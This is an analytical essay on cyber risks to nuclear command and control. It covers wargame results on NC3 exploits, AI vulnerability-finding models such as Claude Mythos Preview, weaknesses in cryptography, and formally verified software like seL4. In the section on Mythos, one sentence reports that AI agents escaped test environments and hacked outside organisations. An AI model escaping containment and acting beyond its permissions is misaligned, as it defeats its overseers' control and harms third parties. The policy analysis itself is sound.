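The players acted as the cabinet of an invented country, Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal nuclear forces and a comparable army and economy. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declares the region its own and says it will defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

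Each team had four to six members, who took roles such as head of state and minister of defence. For each crisis, they chose from a list of sixteen actions, ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack, and explained their plan in writing. Afterwards, each player answered a survey. The two crises took about three hours in total.

The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit targeted Other State's NC3, had a "high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with the vulnerability learned from their own intelligence service that Other State had such an exploit against them, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness.

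Three theories made different predictions:

- **Fear:** Vulnerable teams will worry about losing their weapons, so they will go on alert, delegate launch authority or strike first.
- **Caution:** Vulnerable teams will hold back because they cannot be sure what would happen, and teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability will leave their exploit unused.
- **Overconfidence:** Teams with an exploit will trust it too much and attack the rival's nuclear forces. This is close to Gartzke and Lindsay's theory of secret access.

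### Which teams used nuclear weapons

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive moves. In the second crisis, 85 percent of teams launched air attacks and 81 percent put nuclear forces on alert. Only 9 percent used nuclear weapons, and all of those teams had a cyber exploit.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyber attack on rival's NC3, second crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
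|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, combined with the group below | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | See above | 0% |

Almost 90 percent of the teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert in the second crisis. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so, which is the opposite of what the fear theory predicts.

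*Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives no significance tests in its main text, but it lists the size of each group, which allows a rough check. About five of the 24 teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, as did three of the 26 with both and none of the 47 without an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all eight nuclear users would have one is about 0.4 percent, so the result is probably not luck.

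Other differences are less certain. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between five of 24 and three of 26 about three times in ten, so the game does not show that a one-sided advantage is more dangerous than a mutual one. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first crisis could also be due to chance.

The small sample also limits the evidence against the fear theory. None of the 23 teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, but if each such team had a 5 percent chance of doing so, there would still be about a 31 percent chance of seeing no cases among 23 teams. A 5 percent risk of nuclear war would be alarming, and this experiment could easily have missed it.

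### Restraint in a country under attack

Among players who had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work, including one who reported "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real".

This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's suggestion that a state which discovers vulnerabilities in its nuclear command may compromise instead of striking first. That is encouraging for crisis stability but less so for deterrence, because in the second crisis Other State had already invaded, and the players' doubts about their own weapons made nuclear retaliation less likely.

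### Delegating or automating the launch

Some vulnerable teams looked for ways to retaliate even if the rival cut their communications. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability gave lower-level commanders authority to launch after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State that it had done so. Another wanted "dead hand orders", which would trigger retaliation without a new decision by the leadership. A third planned to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

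Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to delegation or automation, but give no percentages. Neither option was on the list of sixteen actions, so the teams that chose them came up with them on their own, and other teams may have favoured them without writing it down. The plans resemble the Soviet Perimeter system and North Korea's 2022 law, which suggests that they were plausible.

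Plans that let commanders fire if they lose contact lower the risk of attack but raise the risk of an accidental launch. Suppose a state sees a 2 percent chance that its rival will try to disarm it during a crisis, and delegation would lower this to 0.5 percent. Suppose also that communications fail by accident in one crisis out of ten, and each commander who loses contact then has a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake. With five commanders, delegation adds about 0.5 percentage points of risk, so the total falls from 2 to about 1 percent. With 20 commanders, it adds about 1.8 points, so the total rises to about 2.3 percent.

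The vulnerability could therefore lead to nuclear use without causing a deliberate first strike. The game could not measure this danger because no commander lost contact and the game ended when the teams handed in their plans.

### Why teams trusted their exploits

In the first crisis, 45 percent of the teams that had an exploit and no vulnerability used the exploit, about twice the rate among teams that had both. Some of the vulnerable teams seem to have held back because they feared a similar attack in return. By the second crisis this effect had disappeared, and 92 percent of the vulnerable teams attacked.

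The most common reason players gave was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought a cyber attack was less escalatory than the alternatives, partly because it was covert. But 43 of the 97 teams in the second crisis described a counterforce campaign in their written plans, and the cyber attack was often only the first step. Twenty of the 43 planned to use a cyber attack against Other State's nuclear forces, and 19 more combined one with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. The remaining four planned a counterforce campaign without a cyber attack, and none of them had an exploit.

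Schneider and colleagues conclude that exploits emboldened the teams. The random assignment supports this for nuclear use, but the counterforce figures are harder to interpret because the paper does not break them down by group. Some teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans. They may have already decided to attack the rival's weapons and then added a cyber attack because it seemed useful. The researchers see these invented exploits as a sign of overconfidence, but every team's form listed "cyber attack on nuclear C3" among its sixteen actions, which may have suggested the idea.

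It is also unclear whether teams with a real exploit were overconfident. The researchers had told them it would probably work, and Other State was considering a nuclear attack. Whether using an exploit is a reasonable last resort or reckless depends on how likely an attack is without it. Suppose an exploit fails one time in ten, and failure means certain nuclear retaliation. Using it then carries a 10 percent risk of a nuclear attack. That is half the risk of doing nothing if the team thinks an attack is 20 percent likely, but five times the risk if it thinks an attack is 2 percent likely.

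The evidence for a double standard is better. The handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, yet players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the rival's. Some vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, although the researchers had told them that nobody knew how to do so.

In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 podcast interview with Texas National Security Review, Schneider says she had expected uncertainty to be the main path to war. She now worries more about attackers who feel certain they know where a network is weak.

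### How far the results apply to real leaders

The players were unpaid volunteers, and 71 percent of them were American. Fifty-six percent had worked for at least 15 years, and about one in six was a nuclear expert. Schneider told The Record that cyber and nuclear experts played the crises in much the same way, though cyber experts used their tools with more nuance. The results are therefore less likely to depend on amateurs' choices, but few of the players had ever governed a country.

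Players did not face death, loss of office or public anger, so they might take more risks than real leaders. They might also take fewer, because real leaders face exhaustion and pressure from their armed forces. The 9 percent rate of nuclear use is therefore a poor forecast of what real leaders would do. The comparison between groups is more reliable, since all the teams played under the same artificial conditions.

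The teams also had no live opponent. Other State never reacted to their moves, and no team found out whether its exploit had worked. No team with an exploit faced a team that believed its own weapons were safe, so the game tested only half of Gartzke and Lindsay's theory. Having two such teams play against each other in the same crisis would show whether they fail to reach a deal.

The exploit was unusually powerful. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that one cyber attack could stop all launches only if a state had built a highly centralised network with little backup. They chose this worst case because they expected cyber operations to have little effect. This choice makes the caution of vulnerable teams more convincing, because they did not strike first even under an extreme threat. The boldness of teams with exploits is less convincing, since a real government would probably have a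 less powerful exploit and advisers who knew its faults.

### Why cyber incidents seldom escalate

*Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) describes whether cyber operations escalate conflicts as "one of the most debated and important questions" in the field. Most evidence so far points to restraint. The studies Schneider cites in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* suggest that cyber operations do not make crises more violent and sometimes calm them. RUSI notes that states have been reluctant to answer cyber attacks with economic or military force.

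The Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us* describes Schneider's study of earlier games, held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016 with 150 to 200 officials and experts in each. Players were consistently restrained in their use of cyber weapons, even as the adversary and the intensity of the crisis changed from game to game. In simulations described by The Monkey Cage (2018), players tended to try military, economic or diplomatic tools before cyber ones. The 580-player game may have turned out differently because the chance to stop a nuclear attack with its exploit was more tempting than ordinary disruption.

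Researchers disagree about why victims react so mildly to cyber attacks. Good Authority reports a survey experiment in which Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same consequences, even when thousands had died. Schneider thinks the work of tracing a cyber attack creates emotional distance from it. *Responding to uncertainty*, another survey experiment, argues that an attack's covertness matters most, including how certain the victim is of the culprit and how soon it finds out. If that is right, a cyber attack the victim could trace immediately might provoke as much anger as a missile.

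These studies mostly concern how people react to being attacked, while the boldest teams in the 580-player game were those planning an attack. Both findings can be true, because a cyber attack may rarely provoke its victim, but the attacker's confidence in it may lead to air strikes that do provoke the victim. The record of real incidents is also biased, because governments presumably avoid cyber attacks that they expect to start a war.

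### When a rival's military AI is unknown

Uncertainty seems to have had a different effect in a smaller set of games about AI. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran two exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis in which the players' country, Green State, defends an ally against a nuclear rival, Purple State. One group knew how far Purple State had built AI into its forces and decision-making. The other knew that Purple State had military AI but didn't know how Purple State used it.

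The crisis had three rounds. It began as a dispute, moved to limited missile strikes on the ally and ended with large conventional attacks, including on Green State's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. Purple State followed a script and escalated regardless of what the players did.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their initial strategy or their estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. In the final round, however, players who did not know how Purple State used AI chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response, hoping that a heavy blow would stop the war from growing. Players who knew chose limited strikes and tried to leave the rival a way out.

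The groups also discussed different targets, though the difference was not statistically significant. Players who knew about the AI considered attacking or deceiving Purple State's decision-support systems to slow the crisis down, while those who did not know preferred to hit weapons. Some players worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its AI working from old data and giving worse advice.

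With only 29 players, the lack of a significant difference in nuclear risk estimates is weak evidence that the groups did not differ. If players' ratings on the six-point scale typically varied by about one point, the game could reliably detect only differences of about a point or more between the groups. The one significant result could be due to chance. CSIS reported at least six comparisons, and six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time even if no real differences existed. Players in each group also talked to one another, so their answers were not independent.

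The result is still plausible, and it need not contradict the 580-player game. A state that doubts its own nuclear weapons has reason to hold back, but it may have reason to attack harder if it doubts an enemy's abilities once fighting has started.

### Newer experiments with human players

Few games with human players have followed up on these questions directly. The archive entry for Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* describes a series that varied the structure of early-warning networks and the cyber vulnerabilities of nuclear platforms, but it gives no results. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) calls for many more experiments on how AI advice would affect people making nuclear decisions. He is concerned that people may defer to the software, especially when short of time.

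*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026), the largest recent study, examines whether threats can prevent cyber attacks. It analyses 394 games of Tantalus, an online game, with 1,090 players. Players choose an action, receive any threats from other players and may then change it before acting. This lets researchers observe successful deterrence, which is almost impossible in real life because an attack that never happens leaves no trace. The data date from 2024 or earlier, since Sandia Lab News (2024) reported the same number of games.

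Players' threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than their nuclear threats. Players planning a cyber attack were as likely to back down when threatened as those planning a conventional one. Yet players made far fewer threats when they expected a cyber attack than a physical one, as if they considered cyber attacks inevitable. Booth and Reddie think governments may be making the same mistake.

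Tantalus did not specifically test attacks on nuclear command, where the temptation to strike may be stronger, since most vulnerable teams with an exploit in the 580-player game used it in the second crisis despite the risk of a similar attack in return. Those teams knew of the danger, but their opponents had not explicitly threatened them. A state that suspects an intruder could try warning that it would treat any interference with its nuclear command as a grave escalation. Unlike delegating launch authority, this would leave the launch decision with its leaders.

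## AI models that find software flaws, 2026

The organisers of the wargame gave some teams an exploit, but a real government has to find a vulnerability, write an exploit for it and deliver that exploit to the right machine. The first two steps used to require skills that few people have. In 2026 AI models made both much easier, for the owners of weapons as well as for their enemies.

### Claude Mythos Preview

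On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers), with some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could search their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

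The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It found another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

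Such combinations are a problem for security teams that fix the worst flaws first and leave the minor ones. A program with 10 minor flaws has 45 possible pairs, while a program with 100 has 4,950. If one pair in 1,000 allows a serious attack, the first program probably has no such pairs and the second has about five. A human team would struggle to check thousands of pairs, but a model can keep checking them.

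### How large the advance was

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate skills. On an index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

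The advance in finding flaws was harder to measure. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record for 21 major organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had reportedly already searched.

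The curl result is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that findable flaws in a program can become scarce. Few weapons have been scrutinized as closely as curl, and some had never had a security test when GAO studied them in 2018.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn writes, however, that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Later events have weakened that doubt. By September, according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations.

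Restricting Mythos gave defenders only a short head start. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, that it expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On September 1, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that the company would initially limit the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few months is very little time for forces whose major weapons take over 12 years to deliver.

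### The test on classified systems

At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command.

On June 23 an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, published by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive systems. It had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

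Warner described access, while the official described vulnerabilities, which an enemy would still have to reach and exploit. The official's version is more precise, but neither said how many systems the model examined, whether it started from inside the network or whether it could read the source code. One of the Pentagon test teams whose results GAO reviewed got into a weapon in an hour, so speed alone would not be new. But an agency can run many copies of a model at once, while a human team can attack only a few systems at a time.

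A foreign planner who took Warner's statement literally might assume that his own country could use a similar model to break into American command systems, and might attack because of that mistake. He would be overlooking the help that American agencies gave the testers.

The government's attempt to keep the technology from foreigners also affected American defenders. In June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company responded by disabling them for every customer. The NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos too, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems*. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, arguing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right,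 the order hindered defenders more than attackers. By October, Anthropic was offering approved security teams a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

### Searching first and repairing later

A weapon's owner has the source code and can search it for flaws before the weapon enters service. How much this helps depends on what the enemy's model can find. Suppose a weapon has 100 flaws and the owner fixes 90. If the enemy has an even chance of finding each of the other 10, independently, it will find at least one about 99.9 percent of the time. If the enemy's model can detect only flaws that the owner's model found and the owner fixed, the enemy will find none. The owner therefore needs a model at least as good as the enemy's and must fix every flaw it finds.

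Repairs have been slow. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software by early June, and that the maintainers had fixed 97. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's disclosure ledger and 202 had a fix. These figures may leave out repairs that Anthropic's partners made to their own software. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the shortage of patches odd and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail to explain it.

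Armed forces are likely to patch flaws even more slowly, because they have to retest and reapprove a weapon after a change, which can take months. Civilian patches can make this delay more dangerous, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a commercial component to find the flaw while a missile containing that component still runs the old version.

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, warned in September that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, "to our potential peril". He said that zero-days had increased tenfold, that attackers could now chain seemingly minor flaws together, and that his forces could no longer postpone patches and upgrades.

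Fast updates are also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. An army that rushed a faulty update onto its command network during a crisis could cut off its own units, much as Russia cut off Viasat's customers.

AI agents that repair networks automatically could cause similar damage. Stanton said he would not accept an agent that changed settings in ways he did not understand, because it might cut an infantryman's radio link during a fight.

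### Old and isolated systems

Some military software was hard to attack partly because few people understood it, and AI models weaken that protection. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) warns that these models speed up the search for flaws in old and custom-built systems, which are also difficult to modernise. Attackers do not always need the source code. Anthropic expected its partners to use the Mythos model on compiled programs, the form in which software runs on a machine, so an enemy could search the software from a captured drone for flaws.

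Isolation protects a system better than age does, because an attacker has to reach a flaw before using it. IANS's advisers recommend isolating systems and dividing networks into segments. But few military systems are completely isolated, since a missile needs maintenance equipment and spare parts, and a command post has to receive data from its sensors. Isolation can also delay patches, so an intruder who gets in through a supplier or an insider may find many old flaws unpatched.

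As digital equipment replaces old parts of the American nuclear network, the network's owners should use AI to search the new software for flaws before connecting it, while they can still fix them without interrupting a warning system.

### Why command links depend on cryptography

Anyone within range can pick up a radio signal, so armed forces protect their orders with cryptography. Encryption stops an enemy from reading an order, and authentication lets the receiver check who sent it and whether anyone altered it. One method of authentication is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. A drone can also use signatures to reject any software update that does not come from its maker.

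An enemy that broke the encryption could learn where forces were and what they planned to do. If an enemy could forge signatures, it might send its own orders or install its own software on a whole fleet while the links appeared to work normally. If several routes to a missile crew shared a signature method, the same forgery would work on all of them.

AI models began to affect this field in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI's ability to find such attacks had arrived at a good time, because the world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future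 quantum computers.

Around the start of December, Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said the method did not break either standard in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate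 threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards, or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Public information is therefore not enough to tell whether any military link is at risk.

The government responded by hurrying the replacement of old cryptography. NSA (2026) rules require new commercial equipment for national security systems to support post-quantum methods from 2027, and require older systems that cannot do so to be phased out by 2030. Some equipment will need new hardware. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that the signature checks built into a device may be difficult to update during its lifetime. Approved replacements are also scarce. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) counts only 16 certified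 post-quantum implementations as of September, and warns that deploying them on equipment that is not ready would cause outages.

Replacing a signature method in time can prevent forgery, but new encryption cannot protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. War plans, unlike patrol orders, might remain valuable to them for years.

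The December statement may also worry Russia and China. They now know that American companies have told the US government about undisclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but they do not know which of their own communications links, if any, have those weaknesses. Like hints about sabotaged missiles, this uncertainty might discourage an attack, or it might make officers distrust genuine orders in a crisis.

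### More confidence or shorter-lived access

Faster discovery gives attackers more flaws to use, but it also helps defenders close them. A simple model shows which effect is stronger. Suppose an attacker finds n usable flaws a year in a weapon, at random times, and each stays open for T years on average. The chance that at least one is open on a date the attacker chose long in advance is

1 − e^(−nT).

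| Flaws found per year | Average time each stays open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 63% |
| 10 | 1 year | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 62% |
| 10 | 1 week | 17% |

In the first section's conventional example, the challenger had to be more than five-sixths sure of its access before attacking. If it finds one flaw a year, it is not sure enough. If AI lets it find ten times as many and repairs are no faster, it is sure enough to attack. To deter it again, the defender has to close flaws within about nine weeks on average, which is hard if testing a patch takes months. Defenders could also use AI to find flaws first, which would reduce n. The tenfold increase comes from Stanton's remark about zero-days in general and may be too high or too low for a particular weapon.

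Patching a flaw often fails to remove an intruder, contrary to the model's assumption. Someone who has used the flaw to steal a password or install hidden software may keep access after it is patched. Defenders therefore have to search for intruders as well as flaws. An intruder who learns that a search is about to begin has a reason to act before losing access, so a government should avoid announcing one during a crisis.

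A large supply of flaws could also change how states threaten each other. A state that knows of only one flaw in a target's systems gives up its advantage by revealing it, which is the commitment problem Gartzke and Lindsay described. If it knew of ten, it could reveal one, let the target repair it, and still be believed when it hinted at others. That would make cyber access more useful in bargaining and might prevent some wars that begin because one side does not know about its own weakness. But if the revealed flaw were in a nuclear command system, the target would have good reason to fear that its enemy knew of more, and might give field commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons.

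## The DARPA secure helicopter and other technical defences

Defenders who repair flaws one at a time have to keep finding them before their enemies do. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA tried another approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. Engineers rebuilt the software of two aircraft so that they could prove mathematically that it lacked certain kinds of flaw. Hackers had easily taken over both aircraft at the start of the program, but they could not do so after the software was rebuilt.

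### Two aircraft and a well-informed red team

The aircraft were a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber attacks. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 a red team gained enough access to its computers to crash it or send it anywhere.

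Kathleen Fisher, who founded the program, describes very generous conditions for the attackers in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. She writes that the red team had all the source code and documents and took part in design meetings. It tested the aircraft at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases.

The red team had six weeks with the rebuilt helicopter and failed to break in. DARPA then gave the team access to the part of the computer that ran the camera, as if it had already hacked that part, but the team still could not reach anything else. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) dates this test to the summer of 2015. In February 2017, the red team attacked the helicopter during a flight in Arizona with two test pilots on board, using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick that someone had inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems,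 but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

Programme officials in GAO's 2018 study complained that testers knew more than an enemy would. That objection has some merit when a red team breaks in, but inside knowledge makes a red team's failure more convincing. However, the published accounts come from DARPA and people who built the system, and a hostile state could spend years on an attack instead of six weeks.

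### Keeping an intruder in one compartment

The helicopter's original mission computer ran a single large program, so an intruder in any part could reach the rest. Engineers first moved the program into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one, which added no security by itself. They then split it into compartments and rewrote the critical ones, which handled communications, cryptography and mission management. They kept the camera's old software but gave it its own compartment. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in mathematical proof, did most of this work.

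The compartments run on seL4, a microkernel, which is a small core program that controls which software may use which memory and devices. Its developers formally verified it by writing an exact specification of what the kernel should do and proving that its code does it. A separate program checked every step of the proof, which covers all possible inputs rather than only those a test tries. The developers also proved that no component can gain more access than the system's policy allows, change data without permission, or read another component's data without permission.

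Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a demonstration at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in which hackers entered an ordinary quadcopter through its camera, overwrote the encryption keys that protected its control link and flew it to their own base. The HACMS design prevents this by giving the camera's software no access to those keys.

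Compartments also make slow repairs less dangerous. In the previous section's model, an attacker that finds ten usable flaws a year, each open for five weeks on average, has a 62 percent chance of having at least one open flaw on a chosen date. If nine of the ten are in compartments from which an intruder cannot reach the flight controls, the attacker's chance of being able to hijack the aircraft on that date falls to about 9 percent.

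### What the proofs did not cover

The red team did control the helicopter's camera. A helicopter that flies safely without a working camera cannot do reconnaissance, and deterrence by denial depends on that reconnaissance. An invader could stop a whole fleet of drones from doing it by disabling their cameras, without hijacking any of them.

A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that each number in the output be no larger than the next, a program that is given 7, 3, 5 and returns 1, 2 meets it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

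The seL4 proofs also depend on assumptions about the machine, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The hardware must work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with it. The main proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct and leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that devices able to write directly to memory behave correctly. A faulty chip, or a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory, can break the guarantee. The proof of secrecy does not cover timing channels, through which an intruder infers secrets from how long operations take.

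A verified kernel can still pass on false sensor data. An attacker in the camera compartment could at worst send incorrect data to the mission manager, which checked what it received. But Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) notes that the camera can guide the helicopter. It locks on to a point on the ground and calculates the coordinates, and the aircraft circles that point. A wrong but plausible position might pass the checks. The kernel can guarantee that the data came from the camera, but not that it is correct. The security argument did not cover jamming.

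The proof also does not cover learned models, because nobody can specify exactly what a tank looks like. Engineers can instead put the model in a compartment and let a small verified program enforce the limits on where the drone may attack.

The HACMS engineers proved theorems about the kernel and its configuration, but their argument that the whole vehicle was secure was partly informal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens both drones protected by the HACMS approach and drones protected only by software that monitors their behaviour in flight.

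### Cheaper proofs

Such proofs have remained rare because they take so much labour and money. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C code. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* puts the cost of the HACMS aircraft project at $18 million over four and a half years.

AI is now reducing the labour of formal verification. Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on an organisation's own computers that proved 52 percent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27 percent, on a different selection of theorems. The model was given human-written definitions and intermediate results, so it was filling in parts of an existing proof rather than planning a new one. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software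 Verification* (2026) still reported that language models had failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of corrections.

By the autumn, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had gone much further. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to help prove properties of xv6, a small but complete operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including developing the method, and exposed 11 bugs in xv6. If only those two worked on it, that is little more than half a person-year. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, but a program checks it, so nobody has to read it. People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it expresses the properties they want. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also designed the overall plan themselves, and their instructions to the agents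 were about three times as long as their paper.

Their theorem guarantees that the system never produces a wrong output, but not that it produces any output. It also does not rule out one program leaking data to another. It therefore covers only the "never" half of the "always/never" requirement for nuclear command. A launch network that never transmitted an order would satisfy such a theorem but would not deter an adversary. HACMS did better on "always", since Fisher reports a proof that the vehicle would act on every authenticated message it received.

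Engineers are also verifying cryptographic software. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind a widely used proof checker, quotes a Microsoft engineer who works on the company's cryptographic library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This could help defenders keep up with AI models that search for flaws, because verification removes flaws before the models can find them. Attackers will instead target the hardware, the unverified code and gaps in the specification.

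### Moving the method into service

DARPA's current program, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary engineers use these tools. It lasts 42 months and includes its own red team, according to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*. One team, led by Collins Aerospace, is working on drone software and on a mission computer for small drones launched from other aircraft (Collins Aerospace, 2025). Proofs have also become easier to transfer between computer platforms. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) reports that the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified version of seL4 rose from 13 to 90 percent in a year.

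In June 2025, DARPA and the Air Force announced that they would use such tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone already in service (DARPA, *Accelerating cyber resilience*, 2025). MeriTalk reports that such projects last about 24 months, and that DARPA is also offering to fund red-team tests before and after smaller retrofits. Those tests should show how much a retrofit improves the security of equipment that was not designed for it.

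At the 2026 seL4 summit, engineers described versions for satellites, Army ground vehicles and a throwable reconnaissance robot. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned there that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable (seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026)). Montgomery and Borghard raised the same concern about networks of weapons that each seem secure.

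### Zero trust and its deadlines

HACMS engineers assumed that an intruder already controlled one part of the aircraft. Zero trust applies that assumption to an entire network and checks every request. It mainly protects against stolen accounts and intruders who move from a weak system to a more important one.

The Pentagon started with office and command networks and is extending the method to weapons and to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as power supplies and fuel pumps. DoW CIO (2025), the Pentagon's chief information office, gives these fiscal years for unclassified and secret systems:

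| | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 2027 | 2032 |
| Operational technology | 2030 (provisional) | 2033 (provisional) |

The Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Moving Forward with Zero Trust Cyber Policy from Pentagon* (2025) gives the end of 2027 as the zero trust date for operational technology as well. But an official quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) said that weapons and operational technology would take longer, until about the end of the decade, because they do not connect or operate like office computers. Many are normally offline, so security staff cannot monitor them daily. These systems still matter in a war because an enemy might ground aircraft by cutting off a base's utilities.

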